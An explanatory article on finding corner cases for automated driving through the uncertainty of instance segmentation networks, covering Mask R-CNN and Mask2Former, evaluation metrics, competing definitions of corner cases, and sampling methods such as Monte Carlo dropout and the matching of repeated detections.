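# Corner-case detection in autonomous driving using the uncertainty of instance segmentation networks

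## What does an instance segmentation network report, and what does it leave unsaid?

Before an automated vehicle can plan where to drive, it has to work out what is around it, a step called perception. Most vehicles combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance by laser. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), for instance, contains driving data from cars with six cameras, five radars and one lidar each. The cameras supply most of the detail about what kind of thing an object is, and neural networks trained on hand-labelled images turn the pictures into a list of objects.

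An instance segmentation network finds each separate object in an image and gives its class, a box around it and its outline. These networks tend to do well on what is common in their training images and worse on rare or difficult situations, called corner cases. Nobody labels the images a car takes while it drives, so failures are not detected automatically. One way to find corner cases without labels is to measure how uncertain the network's output is, and how to do that depends on what the output contains.

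### Four ways to divide up a street

Suppose a street scene contains two trucks, one partly covering the other, with pedestrians on the pavement and houses behind. Object detection puts a box and a class name on each truck and each pedestrian. Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class but does not distinguish objects of the same class, so the two trucks form a single region labelled "truck". Instance segmentation gives each truck its own class, box and mask, which is the set of pixels that belong to that truck.

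*Panoptic Segmentation* (Kirillov, He and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes countable "things", such as people and cars, from uncountable "stuff", such as road and sky. It proposed a task in which a network gives every pixel a class and, if the class is a thing, the number of the object it belongs to. A pixel on the border between the trucks must therefore go to one of them, whereas instance segmentation allows it to be in both masks. Instance segmentation also requires a confidence score for every object, which the semantic and panoptic tasks do not, and this score is the only indication of uncertainty in the standard output.

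### Mask R-CNN

Much of the work on corner cases uses Mask R-CNN. He, Gkioxari and colleagues (*Mask R-CNN*, 2017) built this network by adding a mask output to an existing object detector.

A large network called the backbone turns the image into a feature map, a coarser grid whose cells hold numbers that summarise the picture around them. A smaller network, the region proposal network, scans this map and proposes boxes that might contain an object of any kind, up to 1,000 per image in the main version. For each box, the network cuts out the matching piece of the feature map. Earlier detectors rounded the box to whole cells, which could move an edge by several pixels when cells were 16 pixels wide. Kaiming He and colleagues instead interpolated between cells, a step they named RoIAlign, which raised mask accuracy by a relative 10% to 50%.

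Three small networks, the heads, work on each piece. The class head produces a raw number $z_k$, or logit, for each of $K$ classes and for "background" (index 0). The softmax function turns these into scores that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=0}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The box head shifts and resizes the proposed box to fit the object. The mask head predicts a separate small grid of pixel probabilities for each class, 28 by 28 in one version, and the network uses the grid for the class that the class head scores highest. *Sampling-based Uncertainty Estimation for an Instance Segmentation Network* (Heidecker, El-Khateeb and Sick, 2023) points out that a wrong class can therefore lead to a bad mask, so an error in one output may have started in another.

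The network produces many proposals for the same truck and removes duplicates with non-maximum suppression. This keeps the box with the highest score, deletes boxes of the same class that overlap it by more than a set amount, and repeats the process with the next-highest-scoring box that remains. It usually works, but when one truck is almost directly in front of another, the second truck's box can be deleted as a duplicate of the first. The mask head then predicts a probability for each pixel in the 100 highest-scoring boxes that remain, and pixels with a probability above 0.5 are counted as part of the object.

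The final mask no longer distinguishes a pixel scored 0.51 from one scored 0.99, and the four box coordinates come with no margin of error. The standard network also returns only the score of the predicted class. Heidecker and colleagues had to alter the class head to get all the class scores, including the one for background.

### Mask2Former

*Masked-attention Mask Transformer for Universal Image Segmentation* (Cheng, Misra and colleagues, 2021) presents Mask2Former, a network that does not use proposed boxes. It predicts a fixed number of masks, 100 by default, and a class for each.

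It also starts from a backbone, followed by a pixel decoder that gives each pixel a vector of features at fairly high resolution. Another 100 vectors, called queries, serve as candidate objects. Over nine layers, each query collects information from the image and adjusts its mask. The novelty is masked attention, in which a query draws only on the part of the image covered by its mask from the previous layer. The network adds zero to the attention logits inside the mask and minus infinity to those outside, so everything outside gets a weight of zero.

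At the end, the network multiplies each query's mask vector with each pixel's vector and maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, the probability that the pixel belongs to that mask. Each query also gets softmax scores over the classes plus a "no object" label. During training, a matching procedure pairs each labelled object with the query that fits it best, and the remaining queries are trained to predict "no object". This discourages the network from producing duplicates, whereas Mask R-CNN removes them after prediction.

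Mask2Former's final confidence for an object is its class score multiplied by the average pixel probability inside its mask. A confidence of 0.72 can come from a class score of 0.9 and a mask average of 0.8, or the reverse, so a reader cannot tell from the final confidence alone whether the class or the outline was weaker. *Prior2Former* (Schmidt, Körner and colleagues, 2025) builds its detector of unknown road objects on Mask2Former's design.

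### Counting hits and misses

A prediction counts as correct if it overlaps the real object by at least a chosen amount. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes or masks share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a truck's true box is 100 pixels wide and 60 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 60 = 4,800 pixels and together cover 6,000 + 6,000 − 4,800 = 7,200, so the IoU is 0.67. With a shift of 40 pixels, the IoU drops to 3,600 / 8,400, or 0.43.

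Under a common rule, a prediction is a true positive if its IoU with a real object is above 0.5 and its class is correct. A prediction with no matching object is a false positive, and a real object with no matching prediction is a false negative. The first box above would pass and the second would count as two errors, a false positive and a missed truck, though a person looking at the picture might call both roughly right.

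Average precision (AP) combines these counts. Precision is the share of predictions that are right, and recall is the share of real objects found. To calculate AP for a class, a benchmark ranks all predictions by confidence, takes the precision at each correct one, and averages over all the real objects, counting 0 for any that were missed. For example, if an image set contains four cars and the network makes five predictions, of which those ranked first, second and fourth are right, precision at the three hits is 1, 1 and 3/4, the missed car contributes 0, and the average is 0.69. Benchmarks differ in how they smooth the precision-recall curve. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) follows the common practice of averaging AP over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and counts a second prediction for the same object as a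 false positive.

This AP is computed per object. Some benchmarks for unknown objects apply the same formula to individual pixels, so the two kinds of score are not comparable.

The largest Mask2Former reached an AP of 50.1 on COCO, a benchmark of everyday scenes. That was a record in 2021 but has since been beaten. Its AP was 72.1 for large objects but only 29.9 for small ones, a weakness that Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. On a road, objects that look small in the image are often far away, which is where an early warning would be most useful.

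AP depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. A network can therefore top a benchmark even if its scores are poor estimates of how often its detections are correct.

### Why the softmax score is not enough

In May 2016, a driver-assistance system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky, leading to the first fatal crash involving such a system. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, suggest that the system might have avoided the crash if it had assigned high uncertainty to that prediction. They offer this as a reason for their research and did not test it on the system involved. The case illustrates the problem with relying on a softmax score, which looks as though it should provide that warning.

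The softmax score often does not show that an object is unfamiliar, partly because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 3, 1 and 1 give the first class a score of 0.79, and so do logits of 13, 11 and 11, so any information about familiarity in the logits' overall size is lost. The scores must also add up to one over the training classes and background, so even the score for an overturned trailer or a loose horse is divided among those labels. Mask R-CNN's scores are also uncalibrated by default, as Heidecker and colleagues note, so the network may be right about more or fewer than 90% of the objects it scores at 0.9.

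Uncertainty in a network's predictions has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data. A distant car may cover only a few pixels, for example, and training on more images will not restore the missing detail. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more training data could reduce it. Kendall and Gal mapped both kinds pixel by pixel on street scenes and found high aleatoric uncertainty along the edges of objects and far from the camera. In one case where the network missed a footpath, epistemic uncertainty increased there but aleatoric uncertainty did not.

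A network may score a vehicle 0.5 for "truck" and 0.5 for "bus" because rain blurs the image, or because the vehicle is clearly visible but of a type missing from the training set. *Prior2Former* argues that a single distribution over classes cannot distinguish between these cases. *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (2019) says that such a distribution captures aleatoric uncertainty but not uncertainty in the model's parameters.

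For corner cases, epistemic uncertainty seems more valuable than aleatoric. Kendall and Gal conclude that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify inputs unlike the training data. They also argue that epistemic uncertainty mostly disappears with large datasets, which would leave little to look for, but a large dataset can still contain few examples of a given class. The finely labelled training images of Cityscapes, a set of city street scenes, contain about 26,900 cars and 200 trains. When He and colleagues moved from the validation images to the test images, AP for cars stayed within about a point, while AP for trains fell from 33.0 to 18.6. Pre-training on COCO raised the test AP for trains to 30.9. This evidence is indirect because they measured accuracy, not uncertainty, but if the weakness came from gaps in learning, one would expect more data to largely repair it, as it did here.

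Researchers have tried to estimate the uncertainty that the network doesn't report mainly in two ways. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network several times with random units switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. Evidential networks are trained to predict a distribution over probabilities in a single pass.

### Uncertainty about one object

An instance segmentation network can be uncertain about more than one aspect of an object. In *Criteria for Uncertainty-based Corner Cases Detection in Instance Segmentation*, Heidecker, El-Khateeb and colleagues (2024) write a detection as a triple $(c, b, m)$ of class scores, box coordinates and mask, and examine how much each varies over repeated predictions.

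Class uncertainty is doubt about what the object is, such as a truck or a bus, or whether there is an object at all. Box uncertainty is doubt about where the object's edges lie. In the 2023 street scene with two trucks, one truck's box varied most on the side where the network had to separate it from its neighbour. Mask uncertainty is doubt about which pixels belong to the object, and it can be confined to a small area. For a truck in the 2024 paper, the outline of the driver's cab hardly changed between predictions, while the join between truck and trailer changed a lot. A box would show little of that. For a vehicle that has to stop behind the truck, doubt about where the truck ends matters much more than doubt about whether it is a truck or a bus.

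If the network misses a pedestrian altogether, it produces no class, box or mask whose spread could be measured. Heidecker and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has this limitation.

### Testing a detector of corner cases

A corner-case detector scores each object or pixel, with higher scores for more suspicious ones. Two common measures of its quality are AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen corner case scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. FPR95 is the share of ordinary cases flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of corner cases. Neither measure accounts for how rare corner cases are. With 20 corner cases among 10,000 ordinary objects, even a seemingly good FPR95 of 10% means 1,000 false alarms for 19 corner cases caught.

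Three general datasets supply much of the material for training and testing:

- Cityscapes has 5,000 finely labelled street images from a recording campaign in 50 cities, mostly German, which deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow.
- COCO, which Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, introduced, has 328,000 images of everyday scenes with 2.5 million labelled objects, most of them nothing to do with driving.
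- NuImages has 93,000 labelled driving images, and according to Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025), in *nuScenes Revisited*, its makers picked about 75% of them as challenging by the uncertainty of an object detector, so it holds more hard scenes than ordinary driving would.

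## What makes a road situation a corner case?

Researchers must decide which objects in the test images are corner cases before they can calculate AUROC or FPR95, but they do not agree on how to decide. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), a survey of people who test automated vehicles, describes corner cases as extreme or rare driving scenarios in which the vehicle may make wrong decisions that lead to severe accidents. This description combines rarity, error and danger, which do not always occur together. In the survey's follow-up, 58.9% of responses mentioned wanting a greater variety of corner cases, but these are hard to collect without first deciding what counts as one.

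Four situations show how the definitions differ: a deer on a country road, fog, a rush-hour traffic jam, and a pedestrian half hidden behind a parked van.

### An unpredictable object in a place that matters

Bolte, Bär and colleagues (2019) gave an early definition in *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving*. In their definition, a corner case requires a relevant object, in a relevant location, that a modern driving system cannot predict. An aircraft that suddenly enters the picture is unpredictable, and a pedestrian behaving oddly far from the car's path is of a relevant class, but neither is in a relevant location. The definition also excludes anything the system can predict, since it should then respond properly, though Bolte and colleagues admit that some people would still call such situations corner cases.

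In their design, to "predict" means to guess the current video frame from the last few. One network makes this guess, and the difference between the guess and the real frame is the prediction error. A second network, for semantic segmentation, shows which class the error falls on and where. Only eight mobile classes count as relevant: people, riders, cars, trucks, buses, trains, motorcycles and bicycles.

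The half-hidden pedestrian fits this definition if they run out in front of the car, but not if they wait. The traffic jam does not count because crawling traffic is easy to predict, and fog does not count because it is not an object. By the wording, the deer should count, at least when it jumps, but the eight classes contain no animals. The segmentation network has to give the deer one of its 19 labels, all of which are wrong, so whether the system detects a corner case depends on which label the deer gets. Bolte and colleagues left this problem to a future detector of unknown objects.

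*CODA* (2022), a dataset of road corner cases, replaces unpredictability with novelty in its definition. An object qualifies if it blocks the vehicle's path, or is about to, and is either outside the common classes or a novel example of one. A deer therefore qualifies on the road but not in a field, where it isn't in the vehicle's way. *CODA* excludes an ordinary pedestrian behind a van, who is a risk but not novel, even though this case fit the 2019 definition best.

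### Lists of levels

In 2020, Jasmin Breitenstein and others sorted corner cases into levels, ordered by how hard they should be to detect. Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, restate the levels and add examples, written almost as stage directions so that other people can record them. From easiest to hardest, the levels are:

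- Pixel level: the camera delivers bad pixel values, either in a small area (a dead pixel, a leaf on the windscreen) or across much of the image (a low sun).
- Domain level: the whole picture looks different but its contents keep their meaning, as with snow or a trip from the city to the countryside.
- Object level: something unfamiliar appears, such as a bear in a residential street.
- Scene level: known objects appear in an unusual place (a fallen tree on the street) or in unusual numbers (a demonstration).
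- Scenario level: the difficulty shows only over a sequence of images, as when a car cuts in without signalling.

The scenario level has three subtypes, which depend on whether the training data contained the situation and whether it could end in a collision. Overtaking a cyclist is a "risky" scenario because it is known but dangerous. Joining a motorway is a "novel" scenario for a system that has never done so, because it is unknown but adds no danger. An "anomalous" scenario is both unknown and dangerous.

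In this scheme, the deer belongs to the object level and fog to the domain level. The rush-hour jam is one of the paper's examples of a scene-level corner case. The pedestrian is harder to classify. Breitenstein and colleagues list a person who steps out from behind a construction trailer as an anomalous scenario, but they treat a pedestrian whose shadow appears before the person does as an object-level case. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) classifies a pedestrian briefly hidden by a passing car as a risky scenario. These situations are not identical, but the choice between "risky" and "anomalous" depends on what the training data contained, which can't be determined from the scene alone.

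Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* that "anomaly" often means an object of an unseen class in work on single images, but often means abnormal movement in work on video. They would rather call the fallen tree an obstacle, because vegetation is a class the network knows.

Florian Heidecker and others extended the scheme in 2021 to cover radar and lidar as well as cameras. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner, 2022) reproduces the extended version. Its sensor layer covers hardware faults, such as a broken lidar mirror, and physical effects, such as dirt on a lens. The content layer covers the domain, object and scene levels, and the temporal layer covers scenarios. Black cars can disappear from lidar data, so a black car may be a corner case for the lidar but an ordinary object for the camera.

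The 2021 extension also has a method layer, for failures of the machine-learning method itself, such as those caused by incomplete training data. Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues (2023), in *What Does Really Count?*, call corner cases on the original levels external, meaning that they occur in the real world, and those in the method layer internal, such as an object the software misses. A deer that the network overlooks therefore belongs to both the object level and the method layer, though its presence on the road is not enough to place it in the method layer.

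Lists of corner cases do have practical advantages. A test team can use one before any network exists, and can stage or simulate the situations on it. Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner built a tool that turns descriptions of corner cases into scenarios for a driving simulator. They note that German law requires makers of vehicles that drive without human supervision in set areas to demonstrate safety on a catalogue of test scenarios. The type of corner case can also suggest a response. When the sun blinds the camera, Bogdoll and colleagues propose, the vehicle could rely more on lidar or radar, a response it could not choose if it knew only that the image was unusual. *ExceptionDrive* (2026), a benchmark for the software that plans a car's route through traffic, still describes corner cases in terms much like these levels.

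### Whatever the network gets wrong

In their 2024 paper on uncertainty criteria, Heidecker and colleagues define a corner case as a situation in which the trained model behaves incorrectly. They judge this by the predicted class and by the prediction's overlap with the real object. On this definition, none of the four situations is a corner case in itself. If the network finds and labels a deer correctly but misplaces the box around a family car in bright sunshine, only the car is a corner case.

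This definition is easy to check against labelled images, and it picks out objects the network can probably still learn from. But the set of corner cases changes whenever someone retrains the network. Suppose a network misses 30 of the 100 deer in a test set. After training on more deer, it misses only 5 of those 30, but it now mistakes ten large dogs for deer. The same photographs have lost 25 corner cases and gained ten. A test set built from one network's mistakes may therefore be quite easy for its successor. The definition also needs labels, so a car cannot apply it while driving.

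### Whatever the training data lacks

Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object that lists of examples ignore the network's training data. They give the example of traffic jams, which are normal for a network trained to drive in them but which the lists treat as anomalies. According to the paper, the Level 3 systems from BMW and Daimler, in which the car drives itself but the driver must take over on request, operated only in traffic jams.

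Their own definition depends only on the training data. Let $\tilde{x}$ be a new image and $\tilde{y}$ its correct label, and let $P_D$ be the distribution of the labelled images $D$ that the network saw in training. The image is a corner case if and only if

$$P_D(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y}) \approx 0$$

In words, the training data contains practically nothing like this combination of picture and content. That can happen in two main ways. In a semantic corner case the content is new, usually in one part of the image, while the picture as a whole looks familiar:

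$$P_D(\tilde{y}) \approx 0, \quad P_D(\tilde{x}_{\text{part}}) \approx 0, \quad P_D(\tilde{x}) > 0$$

Here $\tilde{x}_{\text{part}}$ is the region that contains the new object. A deer on a clear day is a semantic corner case for a network whose training images included no animals. In a covariate corner case it is the picture as a whole that is new, while the content is familiar:

$$P_D(\tilde{x}) \approx 0, \quad P_D(\tilde{y}) > 0$$

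Thick fog over an ordinary street is an example, for a network trained only in good weather. A deer in fog can be both.

Under the formula, fog stops being a corner case once developers add foggy images to the training set. It might also stop being one under the model-error definition after the network is retrained. The two definitions can still disagree, because networks trained on the same data have the same corner cases under the formula, even if one handles fog and another fails.

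The half-hidden pedestrian mostly doesn't fit the formula. If the training images contain plenty of partly covered people, the sight is familiar, and the car needs to drive carefully. Schmidt and colleagues classify such situations separately as "observability" corner cases, in which the current image lacks the information the car needs. A child behind a row of parked cars doesn't appear in the image at all, so the car's only reason to slow down is the general knowledge that children sometimes run out.

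Taken literally, the formula gives zero probability to every photograph outside the finite training set, so anyone who applies the definition has to choose a measure of similarity and a cut-off for "approximately zero". The semantic half of the definition also has a problem, because the paper includes unfamiliar versions of known classes in it. An overturned truck seems to be one, but its label is still "truck", which is not rare in the training data.

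The objection about traffic jams still seems right. Whether a scene is unfamiliar to a network depends on its training data, so no list written in advance can determine it. The lists remain useful for planning tests, because a test team needs specific situations to stage and "anything the training data lacks" is too vague.

### Rare, wrong, uncertain and dangerous

These definitions draw on four properties: rarity, model failure, high uncertainty and danger. They often occur together, which is presumably why one term covers them all, but each can occur alone. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) makes part of this point by treating typical, critical and edge-case scenarios as overlapping groups, so a typical scenario can also be critical.

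Rarity alone does not make a situation a corner case. If a person in a carnival costume stands still beside the road, and the network labels them a person with high confidence and outlines them correctly, the sight is merely unusual. Rarity also depends on where and how much one drives. Porsche's *Identifying corner cases* (2024) reports that the company's detection system found especially many corner cases in Sweden and Finland, partly because of snow. A United Nations working group's draft, quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *Padlet Topics to be addressed for edge cases* (2021), calls rarity relative and refers to events that a full-scale fleet would meet often enough to be a problem. If a deer steps out once in 500,000 kilometres, a driver who covers 15,000 kilometres a year will meet one about every 33 years, while a fleet of 10,000 cars that each cover the same distance will meet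 300 a year.

A network can be wrong even when the situation is common, its confidence is high, and the error is irrelevant to driving. For example, posters with people on them are common, and a detector may mistake a person on a poster high on a house wall for a real person with full confidence. The car has no reason to react to this false detection because the poster is so far from its path.

Uncertainty can also occur by itself. In a row of parked bicycles, repeated predictions may place the border between two neighbouring bicycles differently, while the average outline is accurate enough to count as correct. Parked bicycles are common, and the exact border between them does not matter for a car driving past.

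Drivers often meet situations that are dangerous but otherwise ordinary. For example, a pedestrian steps onto a crossing ten metres ahead, in full view, and the network detects them immediately with a high score. Huang and colleagues put such cases in a separate group of "pertinent entities", which are normal but critical to the current manoeuvre, and argue that a survey of anomalies alone would miss them. The car reaches the crossing in about 0.7 seconds at 50 km/h and about 7 seconds at 5 km/h, but the camera image can be the same in both cases. Breitenstein and colleagues (2023) similarly note that distance alone is not enough to judge how critical a situation is, because speed and direction also matter, and they use time to collision as one of their measures.

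Uncertainty is the only one of the four properties that can be measured directly from a network's outputs, and even then only through approximations such as Monte Carlo dropout. Establishing rarity requires comparing the scene with the training data or with records of real traffic. Finding errors requires labels, and danger depends on distances and speeds, which the spread of a mask does not contain. Detecting corner cases by uncertainty therefore assumes that uncertainty rises where the network is wrong or the scene is unfamiliar. This assumption is more plausible for epistemic uncertainty than for aleatoric uncertainty, which can be high for a familiar object that the network gets right.

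## How is uncertainty drawn from repeated predictions?

A trained network normally gives the same output every time it processes the same image, so estimating uncertainty from repeated predictions requires changing something between runs. Monte Carlo dropout changes which units of the network are active, a deep ensemble uses a different network for each run, and test-time augmentation changes the image. Each method produces several sets of boxes and masks, and much of the difficulty is in working out which of them belong to the same object.

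### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to stop networks from memorising their training data. At each training step it sets a random selection of units to zero, so the network cannot rely too heavily on any one unit. Each step in effect trains a "thinned" network (*Bayesian SegNet*, 2015), and all the thinned networks share their weights. After training, developers usually switch dropout off and rescale the weights, so that one pass approximates the average of the thinned networks.

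Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout on. They run the same input through the network $T$ times, with a new random selection of dropped units each time, and take the mean of the outputs as the prediction. For a single output such as the position of a box edge, the mean and variance are

$$\bar{y} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{y}_t, \qquad \text{Var}(y) \approx \tau^{-1} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{y}_t^2 - \bar{y}^2$$

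The term $\tau^{-1}$ is a noise level that is the same for every input, so any difference in uncertainty between two images comes from how much the predictions vary across passes. If five passes predict the left edge of a truck at pixels 98, 101, 100, 103 and 98, the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is about 1.9 pixels.

The justification is Bayesian. Many different settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, and a Bayesian would average the predictions of all of them, weighted by how plausible the data make each one. This weighting, the posterior, is far too complex to compute for a large network. Dropout provides a cheap substitute. For each layer, training produces one weight matrix $M$, and each pass uses

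$$W = M \cdot \text{diag}(z), \qquad z_j \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p)$$

where $z_j$ is 1 if unit $j$ stays on and 0 if it is dropped. One matrix therefore stands for a whole family of networks. Gal and Ghahramani showed that ordinary training with dropout and a penalty on large weights in effect brings this family close to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a statistical model that assigns probabilities to functions. A developer can apply the method to a network already trained with dropout, without changing it.

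"Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation" describes an experiment in which a handwritten 1 was gradually rotated to give 12 images, and a digit classifier processed each image 100 times. The classifier labelled the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the rest as 7. On the middle images, the softmax score for 5 could be high in one pass, but over the 100 passes it covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1, a spread that a single pass cannot show.

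### Why the spread is read as epistemic

Only the weights change between passes, so the spread of the predictions reflects uncertainty about the weights. Training penalised all the thinned networks for errors on the training data, which pushed them to agree there, but nothing made them agree on other kinds of input. More data should also narrow the range of plausible weights, and Rumberger, Mais and Kainmueller (2020), in *Probabilistic Deep Learning for Instance Segmentation*, give this as the reason model uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows.

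The averaged class scores still mix both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose every pass scores a vehicle 0.5 for "truck" and 0.5 for "bus". The passes agree, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. If half the passes give 0.9 for "truck" and half give 0.1, the average is again 0.5, but the passes disagree. Mutual information distinguishes the two cases. It is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, where entropy measures how evenly the scores are divided. It is 0 bits in the first case and about 0.53 bits in the second.

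The size of the spread depends partly on the developer's choices. Rumberger and colleagues point out that output uncertainty grows with the size of the weights when the dropout rate is fixed, even though a network may need large weights to fit the data well. They instead had their network learn a dropout rate for each layer, with a pull towards 50% that weakens as the training set grows. The learned rates reached 50% in deep layers and stayed near zero at the input and output. With a fixed rate, a spread of four pixels has no absolute meaning, so it is safer to use the spread to rank objects than to read it as a margin of error.

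The theory also assumes dropout before every weight layer. Detection networks usually apply it in only a few places, which treats all the other weights as certain. If the backbone turns an unfamiliar animal into the same horse-like features in every pass, dropout in later layers may produce little disagreement between the predictions.

### Ensembles and altered images

A deep ensemble consists of several networks, each trained separately from different random starting weights. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) introduced their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty and a simple alternative to Bayesian methods. The spread of their predictions is again mostly epistemic, because the networks differ where the training data allows different solutions. An ensemble of five networks needs five training runs, whereas Monte Carlo dropout needs one,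 but the ensemble has no dropout rate to tune. Siddiqui, Starke and Steinbach compared the two methods on three datasets in *Uncertainty Estimation in Instance Segmentation with Star-convex Shapes* (2023) and found an ensemble effective when combined with their own way of matching outlines. Their network describes each object by the distances from a centre to its edge in many directions. This suits compact shapes such as cells, so the result may not hold for trucks with trailers.

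Test-time augmentation keeps the network fixed and feeds it altered copies of the image, such as mirrored or enlarged ones, then reverses the alterations in the outputs so that they line up. Researchers disagree about which kind of uncertainty this measures. *Aleatoric uncertainty estimation with test-time augmentation for medical image segmentation* (2018) treats the spread of the predictions as aleatoric because the variation comes from the image. *ValUES* (2024) argues that it is epistemic because a perfectly trained network would give the same answer for every altered version of a training image, so disagreement suggests that an image differs from the training data. This argument seems stronger for alterations used in training, but it has little bearing on others. In *U-SEG*, Smith and Ferrie (2026) tried adding noise to street images, but segmentation became much worse, probably because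 their network had never trained on noisy images. They kept only mirroring and rescaling.

### Dropout in Mask R-CNN

Morrison, Milan and Antonakos applied dropout sampling to Mask R-CNN in *Uncertainty-aware Instance Segmentation using Dropout Sampling*. Heidecker and Hannan (2021), at the University of Kassel, later used the method to detect corner cases in *Towards Corner Case Detection by Modeling the Uncertainty of Instance Segmentation Networks*. They put dropout layers in the class and box heads, ran each image through the network many times, and grouped the predictions by their box coordinates. They then measured how much each object's position and class varied. The mask head had no dropout, so the system did not separately measure uncertainty about the object's outline.

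The group's 2023 version added dropout to the mask head and the region proposal network. With dropout only in the heads, every pass evaluates the same proposed boxes, so a distant cyclist that no box covers will be missed every time. Dropout in the proposal network varies the boxes too, so some passes may detect the cyclist.

The 2023 version averages class scores over the passes, so it needs the full vector of scores from each pass. Suppose three passes score a vehicle 0.55, 0.60 and 0.40 for "truck" and 0.35, 0.30 and 0.50 for "bus", with 0.10 for background each time. A standard network would return only the top class and its score from each pass, giving "truck 0.55", "truck 0.60" and "bus 0.50", which cannot be averaged class by class. The full vectors give averages of 0.52 for "truck" and 0.38 for "bus", along with a separate spread for each class.

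Another change is to the score threshold below which the network discards a proposal as background. This threshold can distort the spread. If a cyclist's score varies between 0.2 and 0.6 over the passes and the network drops everything below 0.5, only the most confident predictions remain, and the detection looks more certain than it is. A lower threshold keeps the less confident predictions but also keeps more boxes on empty road.

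In their 2024 paper, Heidecker and colleagues also got several predictions per object without dropout by switching off non-maximum suppression in an ordinary Mask R-CNN. A single pass then returned the overlapping boxes that suppression would normally delete as duplicates. These boxes come from neighbouring proposals and one set of weights, so there is less reason to call their spread epistemic.

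### Which boxes belong to the same object?

Combining 100 passes of an image classifier is easy because each pass gives one list of scores. A detector returns a separate list of objects each time, in no fixed order and often of different lengths. If every pass finds all four objects in an image, 100 passes yield 400 predictions, and the output doesn't show which of them belong to the same object.

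Mistakes in the matching change the measured uncertainty. For example, two pedestrians might stand side by side, each 40 pixels wide, with the left edges of their boxes at pixels 100 and 120. Each edge varies between passes with a standard deviation of 2 pixels. If the program merges all 200 boxes into one cluster, the average left edge is at pixel 110 and the standard deviation rises to about 10 pixels, so two easy pedestrians look like one very uncertain one. If the boxes have the same height, the average box has an IoU of 0.6 with each pedestrian, so a benchmark would count one as found and the other as missed.

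The opposite mistake, splitting one object's predictions into separate clusters, hides uncertainty. If half the passes include a truck's trailer and half leave it out, a program may form two tight clusters, each of which looks certain. This is arguably worse for corner-case detection, because the method should detect that disagreement.

A simple way to match boxes is to take them one at a time, adding each to the existing cluster it overlaps most if the IoU exceeds a threshold, and otherwise starting a new cluster. *Evaluating Merging Strategies for Sampling-based Uncertainty Techniques in Object Detection* (Miller, Dayoub and colleagues, 2018) compares this sequential method with others, using 20 dropout passes of a detector that outputs boxes but no masks. Variants differ in whether the boxes in a cluster must share the same winning class, and whether a cluster may contain two boxes from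 the same pass. Two boxes from one pass usually belong to different objects, so banning such pairs would have kept the pedestrians in separate clusters.

The Hungarian method, a standard algorithm for assignment problems, never puts two detections from the same pass in one cluster. It takes the detections from one pass as the initial clusters, then assigns those from each further pass so that the total overlap is as large as possible. Any left over start new clusters. Rumberger and colleagues, who matched masks of worms across eight passes, began with the pass that contained the most objects to miss fewer of them. However, the basic method does not require a minimum overlap, so a stray box can join the wrong cluster and inflate the spread.

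Density clustering groups points where many lie close together and treats isolated points as noise. Miller and colleagues used HDBSCAN, a version that determines the number of clusters itself. They could give it only two numbers per box, such as the coordinates of the centre or of one corner, which left out much of the information about size. For example, a pedestrian in front of the middle of a bus has nearly the same box centre as the bus, so the centres alone barely distinguish them.

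Miller and colleagues judged the methods partly by uncertainty error. This is the average of the share of correct detections that an uncertainty threshold rejects and the share of wrong detections that it accepts, using the threshold that gives the lowest error. Lower is better, and guessing gives 50%. The test images included familiar objects, unfamiliar objects in everyday photographs, and underwater scenes. The table shows uncertainty error and mean average precision (mAP), the average of AP over the classes.

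| Matching method | Uncertainty error | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| No repeated passes | 21.6% | 53.0% |
| HDBSCAN on box corners | 19.8% | 56.2% |
| Hungarian, same class | 18.3% | 56.7% |
| Sequential, IoU 0.9, same class, one box per pass | 18.2% | 58.0% |
| Sequential, IoU 0.95, same class | 17.5% | 56.6% |

The sequential method with the strictest threshold had the lowest error, but its settings are better suited to removing false detections than to measuring an object's uncertainty. At an IoU threshold of 0.95, two identical boxes 100 pixels wide do not match if one is shifted 3 pixels sideways. If an object's box varies more than that, its detections tend to split into several clusters. Miller and colleagues found that some badly placed detections had a low spatial spread under this method.

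The same-class rule causes a similar problem. In one example from *Active learning with MaskAL reduces annotation effort for training Mask R-CNN* (2021), three dropout passes labelled the same broccoli head "head rot", "matured" and "healthy", with scores between 0.59 and 0.71. Grouping by position puts these detections together and shows their disagreement. The same-class rule would treat them as three separate objects, each detected once, and all three would be discarded under Miller and colleagues' minimum of two detections per cluster.

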